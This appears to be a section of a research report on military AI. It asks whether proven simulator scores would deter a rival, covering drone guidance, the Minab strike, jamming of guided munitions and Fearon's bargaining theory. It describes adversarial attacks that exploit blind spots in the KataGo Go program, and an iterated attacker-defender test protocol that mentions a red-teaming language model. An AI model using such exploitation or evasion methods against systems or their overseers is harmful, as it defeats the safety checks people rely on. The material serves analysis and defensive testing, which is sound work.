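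Ukrainian units adopted AI targeting on a large scale for small drones in 2025 and for longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Trench Art. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away said the strike would have been impossible without the guidance. One pilot's account is weak evidence about a rate. But an army short of money and drones would probably not have kept buying the guidance if it made little difference, so the improvement is very likely real even if "70 to 80 per cent" is imprecise.

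There seems to be no public comparison of the hit rate a drone's maker promises with the drone's hit rate in battle. CSIS does give a similar comparison for target recognition. AI software has extended the distance at which drones recognise a target from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to as much as 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 2 kilometres, but its customers would get about half that on average.

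The guidance does much less than the word "autonomous" suggests. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that people still have to identify targets for these drones and retrain the software for new conditions. The high success rates therefore apply only to the last part of an attack, after a person has found and chosen the target.

A laboratory test without jamming might even understate the benefit of AI guidance. Suppose the radio connection survives to the target in 30 per cent of attacks, and pilots who keep it hit half the time. Piloted drones then succeed in 15 per cent of attacks. If the software needs no connection and hits 75 per cent of the time, software-guided drones succeed five times as often. On a range without jamming, the pilots would hit 50 per cent of the time and the software 75 per cent, so the guidance would look only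 one and a half times as good. A state that proved these range results to a rival would understate the advantage of its guided drones in combat.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Maven, a US military system supplied by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran.

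Nobody outside the US government knows what part the software played in the strike. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

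Palantir and the account of outdated intelligence could both be right. If a file still describes a building as a military site after its use has changed, software that processes the file correctly will put the building on a list of targets. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets, its software misidentifies 1 per cent of them, and its files are out of date for another 2 per cent. About 10 strikes go wrong because of the software and about 20 because of the files, and those 20 would go wrong even if the software were perfect.

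People are supposed to catch such errors. A thousand strikes in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but planners probably prepared many of them before the war, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. If the officials are right about the ignored warnings, the people or the procedure failed as well. The American bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also landed where planners had aimed them, without any AI, but software like Maven's lets a force act on old records much faster.

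An attested score for Maven's image recognition would not measure how old the files were or how carefully staff checked them. A rival would have learned more about the system's military value from the pace of the strikes.

### Civilian AI and the work it does

The gap between test scores and real performance is easier to study in civilian work, because people can grade finished jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with tasks from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). The two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. When Epoch's staff graded their work, OpenAI's model averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's. None of the six models Epoch tried met its standard for employees on any of the tasks.

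The 17-point gap casts more doubt on test scores than the Sparrow's history does, because the Sparrow's trials at least ranked two missiles correctly. If A and a third state both proved a score of 950, B could not assume that their interceptors were equally good. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and a different set might narrow the gap or reverse it. Still, a tie on an index that combines several benchmarks should be more informative than a tie on one agreed test.

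AI performance on real work is improving very quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent first scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so even the best model still falls short on most projects. Using the first result to predict AI's abilities a year later would have been badly wrong, and B could make the same mistake by judging future drones by those that overheated in July 2026.

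Military AI is improving unevenly. AI guidance on Ukrainian drones went from rare to widespread in about two years, while the X-62A took more than five years to move from perfect simulated position data to a real sensor. Much of the difference comes from how quickly developers get feedback. A Ukrainian crew learns within minutes whether an attack failed, and the drone's makers can try new software soon afterwards. Fighter tests are expensive and dangerous, and few have been done. Valpiani also pointed out in 2024 that the Air Force had no way to certify that an aircraft controlled by machine learning was safe to fly.

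The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also lack most of what makes war difficult. The client supplies the files and wants the work to succeed, the computer sits in a cool data centre with as much power as it needs, and someone can redo a poor result. Soldiers may have incomplete or false information, an enemy who is trying to make the software fail, and a small computer on a drone with two batteries. They can't repeat a failed interception once the attacking drone has hit its target. Better models will help with some of this, for instance by coping with poor images, but a higher score on the index doesn't mean that a drone in the desert will have enough power.

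B may therefore learn more about A's AI from A's experience of war than from a recent simulator score. In an exercise in Germany in early 2026, Ukrainian drone pilots defeated an American armoured brigade, according to 凤凰网, although the United States is far richer and has some of the world's best AI companies. Exercises have rules that can favour one side, and the pilots' skill may have mattered more than their software. But the Ukrainians had spent years finding out which of their methods failed in battle. If A has been at peace, it won't have had that chance, and its score of 950 can't make up for the missing experience.

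## What happens to a test score when the enemy adapts?

In a war, B would choose the conditions rather than agreeing on them with A, and it would look for those in which A's interceptors do worst. Anything B does to make the interceptors less effective, such as jamming, decoys or new tactics, is a countermeasure.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 engagements in the agreed test include jamming. In those 50, simulated transmitters drown out the radio link that updates the interceptor on the drone's position, so the program has to rely on the onboard camera. A's program succeeds in 931 of the 950 engagements without jamming, or 98 per cent, and in 19 of the 50 with it, or 38 per cent. That is 950 successes in 1,000, but the resulting score of 95 per cent holds only against an enemy who jams one engagement in 20. Against an enemy who always jams, the program would succeed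 38 per cent of the time. If nothing else in the six-step chain changed, A would destroy about 11 per cent of B's drones instead of 27 per cent.

In symbols, let e stand for one thing the enemy might do, including nothing at all. Let p(e) be the program's success rate against e, and let w(e) be the share of the test's engagements in which the simulated enemy does e. The test score S is an average over everything in the test:

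S = Σ w(e) × p(e) = (0.95 × 0.98) + (0.05 × 0.38) = 0.95

The worst case W is the lowest success rate over everything the enemy could do:

W = min p(e) = 0.38, if jamming is the worst that B can do

W can't be higher than S, because an average is never lower than its smallest part. S also depends on the weights w(e), but W doesn't. The people who write the test choose those weights, and the same program would have scored an S of 98 per cent with no jamming in the test and 68 per cent with jamming in half of it.

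A and B can estimate S as precisely as they like by running more engagements, but they can't do this for W. The 50 jammed engagements show that W is probably no higher than about 53 per cent, the top of the usual 95 per cent interval around 19 out of 50. They can't set a lower limit on W, because B may think of a countermeasure that nobody put in the simulator.

B also can't infer the success rate under jamming from the total. A program would score 950 if it succeeded in every engagement without jamming and failed in all 50 with it, but also if it succeeded in all 50 jammed engagements and 900 of the other 950. An attestation can cover the breakdown as easily as the total, so B should ask for it.

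### A shell that passed its jamming tests

The American Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself to coordinates the gun crew enters before firing. Motion sensors inside the shell estimate its position, and GPS signals correct the estimate. These signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so jamming is the obvious countermeasure.

The Army sent the first version of its Excalibur shell to troops before finishing operational tests, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, warned in *XM982 Excalibur Precision Engagement Projectile* that nobody had yet thoroughly evaluated the effect of GPS jamming. The manufacturer then redesigned the antennas and software. In 2009 the Army fired 28 shells of a newer version, 26 of them under jamming. They missed by less than 10 metres on average, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur XM982 Precision Engagement Projectiles*,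 although seven of the 28 didn't perform properly. In a 2010 operational test, the shells had the intended effect on 17 of 21 missions. A third version had its operational test in 2014. It met the Army's accuracy requirement with or without jamming and was 97 per cent reliable, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*.

The shell also had a good combat record. By October 2010 American crews had fired 202 in Iraq and Afghanistan, and about 87 per cent had worked, according to DOT&E. But those enemies were far less able than Russia to jam GPS.

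Ukrainian researchers studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired from American howitzers on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts between December 2022 and August 2023. The confirmed hit rate fell from a peak of 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August, according to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*. Over the same months, the cost per successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Ukraine stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped supplying it.

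The researchers blamed Russian jamming. They relied on direct observation of the strikes and, according to The Washington Post, which obtained their assessment, warned that the later data were incomplete. Crews fired far fewer shells in those months and nobody saw where many of them landed, so the precise rate for the summer is unknown. Kyiv Post suggests other possible causes, such as crews skipping the shell's slow programming or drone operators misjudging a target's position or height. Such mistakes surely happened, but they would have had to become far more common between January and August to explain the drop.

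Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes a more dramatic version that Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute gave Congress, a fall from 70 per cent to 6 per cent after six weeks. Both accounts end at 6 per cent, but the Ukrainian figures are safer to use because they come from a count of shells over a stated period.

The trials had therefore tested the shell's accuracy, reliability and resistance to some jamming, but not its performance against an enemy who could keep changing the jamming until it worked. The public test reports don't give the strength of the jammers on the range, and Ukraine may have fired different versions from the ones in those trials. But *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains how an enemy can adapt its jamming against the JDAM, the guided bomb that did so well over Kosovo and that navigates in a similar way to the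 shell. A receiver may be able to ignore signals from the direction of a jammer and still use satellites elsewhere in the sky. The enemy can respond by placing several jammers in different directions, or by using one powerful enough to drown out the real signal. A trial with one jammer measures p(e) for only one of these arrangements.

In the same Ukrainian assessments, nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, a small American bomb, hit their targets despite the jamming. But Ukraine had received them only in November 2023, and the last report dates from April 2024, so Russia had had less time to adapt to the GBU-39 than it needed to cut Excalibur's hit rate to 7 per cent.

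### Beating a superhuman Go program

Jamming takes information away from a weapon. An enemy can also defeat an AI program that has all its information, by behaving in ways the program's training didn't prepare it for. The clearest experiments use the board game Go, at which the best programs have been far stronger than any human for years.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their attacker differently:

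1. They froze a copy of KataGo, so that it couldn't learn from the games.
2. The attacker started with random play and played game after game against the frozen copy. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the attacker considered a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. It could put any position to that network but couldn't see the numbers inside.
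4. Whenever the attacker was winning often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version of KataGo, or let KataGo examine more positions before each move.

Their first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo didn't look ahead. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

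So they trained another attacker against the repaired program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't look ahead, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. Even at 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing that went into KataGo.

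Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. It beat KataGo only because KataGo made blunders that no competent person would make. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

KataGo's strength didn't protect it because that strength was an average over the kind of game it had practised. Programs that learn from self-play meet an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If neither side ever builds a ring and attacks it, neither learns that rings are dangerous, even after millions more games. Similarly, the program in A's interceptor could succeed in 98 per cent of engagements against drones that fly sensibly and fail against a drone that flies in an odd way no sensible designer would choose.

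A program's developers can respond to an attack. KataGo's team set 0.08 per cent of its practice games to start from positions that contained rings. The attacker won none of its 50 games against a later version. After more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's training on ring positions, which its team had continued to expand. In the second, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defended program, and the table compares the results with those of the original attack.

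| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the series | 4,096 | 4% |
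| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped the attacks, but they did make attacking harder. The outside attacker did badly once the defender examined more positions, so the nine rounds had helped. An interceptor would benefit less from this, because it has little time and computing power for each command.

Researchers have not closed the gap since. The paper reached the same conclusion when it appeared at a major AI conference in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with another two-player game. Programs trained against a varied set of opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but new attackers eventually beat every program more than half the time. The published work suggests that developers can make attacks harder but can't yet rule them out.

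B would have a harder job than the Go researchers, who could play as many games as they liked against a copy of KataGo and query its network. B would have to learn from real engagements, losing a drone each time. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack just by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. B's pilots might likewise discover by chance a manoeuvre that works and teach it to others. B could also experiment freely if it captured an interceptor and managed to extract the program.

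### The defender adapts too

The 38 per cent is also a poor forecast, because it applies only if B jams everywhere and A does nothing about it. RUSI points out that a powerful jammer is easy to locate and shell, and that it can disrupt its owner's radios and satellite navigation. If B could use jamming in only a third of its attacks, A's program would succeed in about 78 per cent of engagements. Ukrainian forces have sometimes restored the accuracy of their American rockets by first destroying the jammers with drones.

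A could also repair the weapon. Ukraine began dropping JDAMs in February 2023, and within weeks many missed, some by more than a kilometre, according to The Washington Post. The United States delivered improved guidance systems in May. Russia added more jamming and the hit rate reached a low in July, but it was above 60 per cent for much of the year. A test would have overstated the bomb's accuracy over the year if run in February and understated it if run in the bad weeks of spring.

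Ukraine's defence against Russian attack drones is the closest real parallel to A's. Its crews intercept most of them with small drones that people steer by camera, so the record shows how air defences adapt but not how AI guidance does. The overall interception rate rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). By the summer, Ukraine was intercepting 90 to 95 per cent of the common propeller-driven type, which flies at up to 200 km/h (Moskalenko, 2026, *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*).

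Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 450 of them in June and about 2,850 in August, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*, and Ukraine was stopping only about 60 per cent of them in early September. If Ukraine had proved a 95 per cent success rate against propeller-driven drones in May, the proof would still have been valid in September, but it would not have applied to most of the drones in some attacks.

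By mid-October Ukraine had raised its shoot-down rate against Russia's jet-powered drones to 77 per cent, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*. A score of 60 per cent attested in early September would by then have been 17 points too low. The rate slipped to about 74 per cent between 14 and 24 October, when restrictions on an American military satellite service hampered the fast interceptor drones. That drop is small enough to be chance, but a supplier's decision can also make a score out of date. These are Ukraine's own figures, and they cover the whole defence. Fighter jets, including F-16s, shot down many of the faster drones, so the interceptors' own success rate may have recovered much less.

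How long a test score stays valid therefore depends on the countermeasure. Patt estimated that a new weapon's peak effectiveness lasts about two weeks and that a radio in Ukraine is useful for about three months before somebody has to reprogram or replace it. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that weapons which worked well in 2024 would probably become much less effective within a year. Russia could retune a jammer quickly, but it took longer to move from the propeller-driven drones it had used since 2022 to launching jet-powered drones by the thousand.

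### Testing the speed of adaptation

If both sides keep adapting, B should care how quickly A recovers as well as how good A's program is today. Suppose B introduces a new countermeasure every 60 days, and each one cuts A's success rate from 95 to 38 per cent until A updates its program. A's average success rate is about 52 per cent if an update takes 45 days and about 86 per cent if it takes 10. A program that scores only 85 per cent in good conditions and also falls to 38 per cent, but takes 10 days to update, averages about 77 per cent, which is better than the 95 per cent program with 45-day updates.

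The quantity to measure is how well A could do after t days against the countermeasure that suits it least. Write A(t) for all the programs that A could have ready within t days, and p(a, e) for the success rate of program a against countermeasure e. Then:

R(t) = min over e of [ max over a in A(t) of p(a, e) ]

B picks a countermeasure e, and A then has t days to find its best response. R(t) is A's worst-case score after those t days. At t = 0, A has only its current program, so R(0) equals the original worst case W, which is 38 per cent. If R(10) is 90 per cent, B's countermeasure will give it little advantage after ten days.

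No state is known to have attested such a figure, but the nine rounds in Go suggest how A and B could try. An enclave could hold the simulator while the two sides took turns:

1. A enters its program, and the enclave reports a starting score.
2. An attacking team gets 30 days and a fixed amount of computing to find the most damaging countermeasure the simulator allows. It can run engagements against A's program but can't read it.
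3. The enclave tests the same program against that countermeasure and reports the new, lower score.
4. A receives recordings of the failures and submits an update as soon as it can, within the same limit on computing.
5. The enclave scores the update against the new countermeasure and all the earlier ones, and the next round begins.

B could time A's answers with its own calendar, since it would know when A received the recordings and when the updated score arrived.

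The Go experiment also shows how such a test could mislead. With enough positions to examine per move, each defender in the nine rounds learned to beat the previous attacker more than 95 per cent of the time, but the attacker from outside the series still won 81 per cent of its games at 512 positions per move. A and B should therefore hold back an attacking team that has seen none of the earlier rounds. They should also allow many rounds, because *GPT-Red* (2026), which trained an attacking language model against defending ones, found that some of the strongest attacks emerged only late in training. The attacking team would need a much larger budget than A, since finding attacks in the Go experiment took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

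Some programs adapt without an update. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that reads earlier hands and adjusts its play to exploit its opponent's mistakes. It won significantly more against flawed, hand-written opponents while staying competitive against near-perfect ones, though only in very simple forms of poker. A similar interceptor program could learn from the night's first engagements. A test could measure this by comparing early and late engagements against the same countermeasure. The program's stored parameters, and so its fingerprint, could stay the same throughout.

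A could still make itself look quicker to adapt than it is. It could assign its best engineers to the test for a few months, or prepare answers in advance to the countermeasures it expects. B wouldn't want to use its best countermeasures in a test, since every round would teach A how to beat them. A could also fairly object if B wrote all the attacks. A neutral team could use countermeasures made public in other wars, but A would know about those too.

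A state can change a weapon's software faster than any other part. In early July 2026 Ukraine's military invited manufacturers to demonstrate interceptors that could catch the new jet drones. Several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed. A better steering program might have saved some of them, but a state that can rewrite its code in ten days may still need months to build a faster airframe and produce thousands of them. A simulator wouldn't measure that delay. B could learn more about it by watching how soon A's factories deliver a new model after A announces one.

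## When would a proven score change a rival's decision to attack?

Even if B's generals doubt the simulator, B's leaders still have to choose whether to attack. Analyses of that choice usually start with a model by the American political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why states ever fight, when both would do better to agree beforehand to the settlement the war would eventually produce and avoid the losses of fighting.

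### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for a 50 per cent chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, $50 in expected winnings less the $20 cost, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to the province. Let x be the share of it that A controls, from 0 to 1. Let p be A's chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything, and let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost each side, as a fraction of the province's value. A expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both prefer peace whenever

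p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It always exists if war costs both sides something, neither government likes gambling, and they can divide the province or pay each other instead. With p = 0.8, c_A = 0.3 and c_B = 0.4, the range runs from 0.5 to 1.2, so B prefers peace even if A keeps the whole province. With p = 0.5, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9. B would rather fight than leave A with everything, but both would accept a deal that gave B a little over a tenth of the province.

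Fearon's first explanation for why states miss such deals is private information. Suppose that A has an 80 per cent chance of winning if its AI works in war and 30 per cent if it doesn't, and that only A knows which is true. To avoid war, A would give up nearly half the province in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. B thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI doesn't work. If the province is worth 100 and B demands just under half, A will agree either way and B gains about 50. If B demands nearly everything, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting about 100 and a 30 per cent chance of a war worth −20 to it (a 20 per cent chance of winning 100, less a cost of 40). That averages about 64, so B makes the larger demand and accepts a 30 per cent chance of a war that it would not have risked if it had known that the AI worked.

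Fearon's second explanation for war is a commitment problem, in which both sides know everything relevant but can't trust each other to keep a deal. A test score doesn't solve that problem and can make it worse.

A score also can't settle every disagreement about who would win. Fearon accepts that real analysts may disagree even when they have the same facts, because war is complicated, although he argues that fully rational leaders would disagree only because of private information. Much of the uncertainty about military AI comes from this complexity. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that nobody is sure how armed forces will use AI in war or which uses will work best. A can't prove these things to its rival because it doesn't know them either.

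### What a proof adds to a boast

B should ignore A's claim that its program works if A offers no proof, because A would say the same about a useless program. Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will make whichever one leads its rival to demand least, so the rival learns nothing from it.

German leaders reasoned in this way in July 1914. They had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and Germany's foreign secretary told the embassy in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia's foreign minister then warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Serbia being crushed. The warning was sincere, and Russia mobilised.

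A rival learns more from an announcement if it brings a burden or risk that a weaker or less determined state wouldn't accept. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public promises that a leader would suffer at home for breaking, but many of these steps create a real risk of war. For AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes public commitments to test models and heavy spending on test facilities among the possible signals. Such spending would show B that A's government takes testing seriously, but A could build an expensive test range and still have a poor program.

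In the model in *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022), a strong state can reduce the risk of war by deliberately weakening itself, because strong states fight better with a handicap than weak ones do. For example, A might lend 100 of its 500 interceptors to an ally during the crisis. B could infer that A didn't need them, but A would have to defend the province without them.

An attested score is persuasive for a different reason, which is that a state with a bad program will struggle to get one. Sending it requires very little of A, so A can reveal something about its strength without mobilising anybody. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek out a war to show that it is stronger than others realise, and a proof could give such a state a much easier way to show this.

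The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 shows how much a proof would have to cover. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more than Russia about how ten years of reform and training had changed the Japanese army. It had repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia refused because it didn't believe Japan would dare to attack. Fearon gives two reasons why Japan couldn't correct this belief. The Russians had no reason to accept Japan's word, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder for Japan. An attestation would have removed the first obstacle but not the second. It would also have had to cover the quality of the whole army, because the Russians would have learned little about that from a score for one of Japan's guns.

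### One decision, worked through

Fearon thinks compromise is nearly always possible in principle, but accepts that nationalism has made it hard for leaders to trade territory. Now suppose A refuses to give up any of the province. B gains nothing from peace. It gains 100 if it wins a war, and loses 40 by fighting whether or not it wins. B therefore attacks if its chance of winning is above 40 per cent.

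B would win 20 per cent of the time if A's AI works in war and 70 per cent of the time if it doesn't. "Works" here means that the AI keeps working once B has tried to counter it. If h is the probability that B gives to this, B's chance of winning is

q = 0.2h + 0.7(1 − h) = 0.7 − 0.5h

At first B thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, so q is 45 per cent. An attack is worth 5 on average, so B attacks. B will hold back only if h rises above 0.6, which means odds of more than 1.5 to 1 that the AI works.

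Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief, B multiplies its old odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. B started at odds of 1 to 1, so A needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 1.5. The table compares several things A could send.

| What A sends | Chance of this if the AI works in war | Chance of this if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | B's chance of winning | Value of attacking |
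|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boast | 100% | 100% | 1 | 45% | +5 |
| A proven pass on a weak test | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 42% | +2 |
| A pass on a strong test, from a chip that B half trusts | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 39% | −1 |
| A proven pass on a strong test | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 29% | −11 |

On the weak test, 70 per cent of the systems that would fail in war still pass, so B should attack even if it is certain that A's program passed. On the strong test, only 20 per cent of the bad systems pass, so a proven pass persuades B not to attack. Cryptography makes the score certain, but how far the score changes B's estimate of how the war would go depends on how well the test predicts performance in war.

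In the third row, B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A could and would forge a pass if its program failed the strong test. This makes the evidence much weaker than a sound proof of the same result, but it is still just enough to stop B, which a perfect proof from the weak test is not. A may therefore do better to spend a limited budget on a more realistic test than on a more secure chip.

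A could also run a second test. If it were as weak as the first but independent of it, passing both would give a likelihood ratio of 1.29 × 1.29, or about 1.65, and B would hold back. But another 1,000 engagements in the same simulator wouldn't be an independent test, because a bad program that passed the first time would probably pass again for the same reason. A would need a test with different faults, such as live firings by ordinary crews.

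The threshold of 1.5 is specific to this example. If B began with only a 20 per cent belief that A's AI works, A would need a ratio above 6, which even the strong test would not reach. The AI also has to make enough difference to B's chance of winning. Suppose B would win 42 per cent of the time if the AI works and 48 per cent if it doesn't. B would still start with a 45 per cent chance of winning, but it would now attack even if it were certain that the AI works. A's guidance program may well be in this position, since a perfect program in the six-step chain stopped 29 per cent of B's drones instead of 27.

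Nobody has reliable pass rates like these for military AI. B would have to estimate them from older weapons and from AI's short record in combat, and the published cases over-represent failures. B's generals could reasonably estimate that 70 per cent of bad systems pass while its scientists estimate 20 per cent, and the two groups would then give opposite advice about the same score.

### When silence looks like weakness

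If states could prove their scores cheaply, B could also learn something from a state that didn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently worked out the reasoning in 1981, for sellers who know more than buyers about their goods. Suppose A's true score is equally likely to be 600, 700, 800 or 900, and A can prove whichever it is:

1. If A always kept quiet, B would assume the average, 750.
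2. A would then do better to reveal a score of 800 or 900, so B would conclude from silence that the score was 600 or 700, an average of 650.
3. A would now do better to reveal a 700, so silence would mean 600.

In what economists call unravelling, a state with a mediocre program proves its score only to keep rivals from assuming a lower one. If rivals began routinely exchanging attested scores, a government that had never wanted to take part could come under pressure to join.

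The argument assumes that B knows A has a score and could prove it. If instead half the states in A's position could not prove a score, however good their programs, B would treat a silent state as if it had scored about 717. A state that scored 600 or 700 could then stay silent and be mistaken for one that had no proof to send. No state is yet known to send such proofs, so B can currently infer almost nothing from A's silence.

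Unravelling also fails if disclosure would harm even a strong state, for example because a detailed result would help B to defeat the interceptor. Strong states then keep quiet too. They may also keep quiet out of habit. Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* shows that governments took openness for granted for most of the nineteenth century. The German arms maker Krupp invited foreign artillery experts to watch its guns on the test range, and engineering magazines printed cross-sections of new weapons. Arms makers sold to many countries, and Britain, the leader in naval technology, disliked interfering with private trade. By the First World War secrecy was universal. A rival could have drawn conclusions from a refusal to show a gun in 1880, but not once nearly every state refused as a matter of course.

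Finally, A may not know why B would attack. If B wants the province, a high score may discourage it, but if B mainly fears an attack by A, the same score may alarm it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that a company may do best to keep quiet when it is unsure of its audience's preferences, and A has the same problem.

### Which demonstrations change a rival's mind

*Signals of strength* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that a state may need to demonstrate its weapons before a rival will take them seriously, because military strength is hard to judge before a war. The paper responds to earlier work, which mostly assumed that states hide their strength or display it for prestige. Demonstrations are most necessary when a rival has little other evidence, as with new technology, but they are also hardest to make convincing then, because nobody yet knows how much the technology will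 matter in battle. Both problems apply to A's interceptors.

Lewis (1989) argues in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a RAND note written for the US Air Force, that a revealed weapon deters only if it changes the enemy's assessment, and that to do so it should be shocking, credible and easy for top political leaders to understand. The 950 is credible if B trusts the chip or the proof. It is shocking only if B expected much less. It is weakest on the last condition, because B's president can't check a signature and will depend on experts who may disagree about what it means. A film of an interception is easier to understand but easier to fake. A could improve on both by inviting B's officers to watch live firings controlled by a program whose fingerprint matched the one in the attested test.

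Timing also matters. According to a model by CSIS's Futures Lab, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), a state in a crisis could reveal a new weapon instead of applying direct military pressure. It could also do so to discourage a risk-taking rival or to make up for setbacks elsewhere. In the first two cases, the revelation works by lowering the rival's estimate of its chances of success, so it is useful only if the rival would otherwise think those chances good enough to make an attack attractive.

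Brodie's rule for surprise weapons is stricter. He argues that a state should rarely or never reveal a device that the enemy could quickly counter, but he allows an exception when a rival is planning an attack and expects one special weapon to bring a quick victory. If a device would destroy that confidence, revealing it may be worth the loss of surprise. A's case fits this exception closely because B has a large drone fleet, and B could be planning its attack only because it doesn't know about the interceptors. Mahnken warns in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who discount hidden American weapons may feel confident enough to use force.

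B also needs to believe it will be safe if it holds back, and Lonergan argues that AI can make this harder to believe. A rival may take a threat more seriously if software can carry it out quickly and without further orders, but the rival may also fear that nobody could call the software off. A would need to reassure B with separate evidence that A's officers can stop the interceptors.

### How a proof could make war more likely

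B might decide to attack because it believes the score. This is the commitment problem in Fearon's account of preventive war. Suppose A has proved a score for interceptors that it will deploy next year. B has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, but will have only a 20 per cent chance once the interceptors are in service. Holding the province for a year is worth 1 to B, which values each year at 0.9 of the year before, so holding it for ever is worth 10. Fighting a war reduces B's payoff by 1.

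- If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
- If B waits, the most A can offer is the whole province this year, worth 1. From next year A is stronger and need leave B only 0.1 a year, because a war would then be worth no more than that to B. Those later years are worth 0.9 today, so waiting is worth at most 1.9.

A would promise B a better share forever, but it would have an incentive to break the promise once the interceptors arrived. In Fearon's formula, B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the value of next year relative to this one. Here the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. Better information makes an attack more likely, because B would wait if it didn't believe A's chances were about to improve.

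A can avoid most of this danger by deploying the interceptors first and proving the score afterwards, when B's better moment to attack has passed. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its advantage, so A might also agree to keep its interceptors too few or too short-ranged to cover an invasion of B. But if B's spies learn of the programme before deployment, A may need to say something about it sooner.

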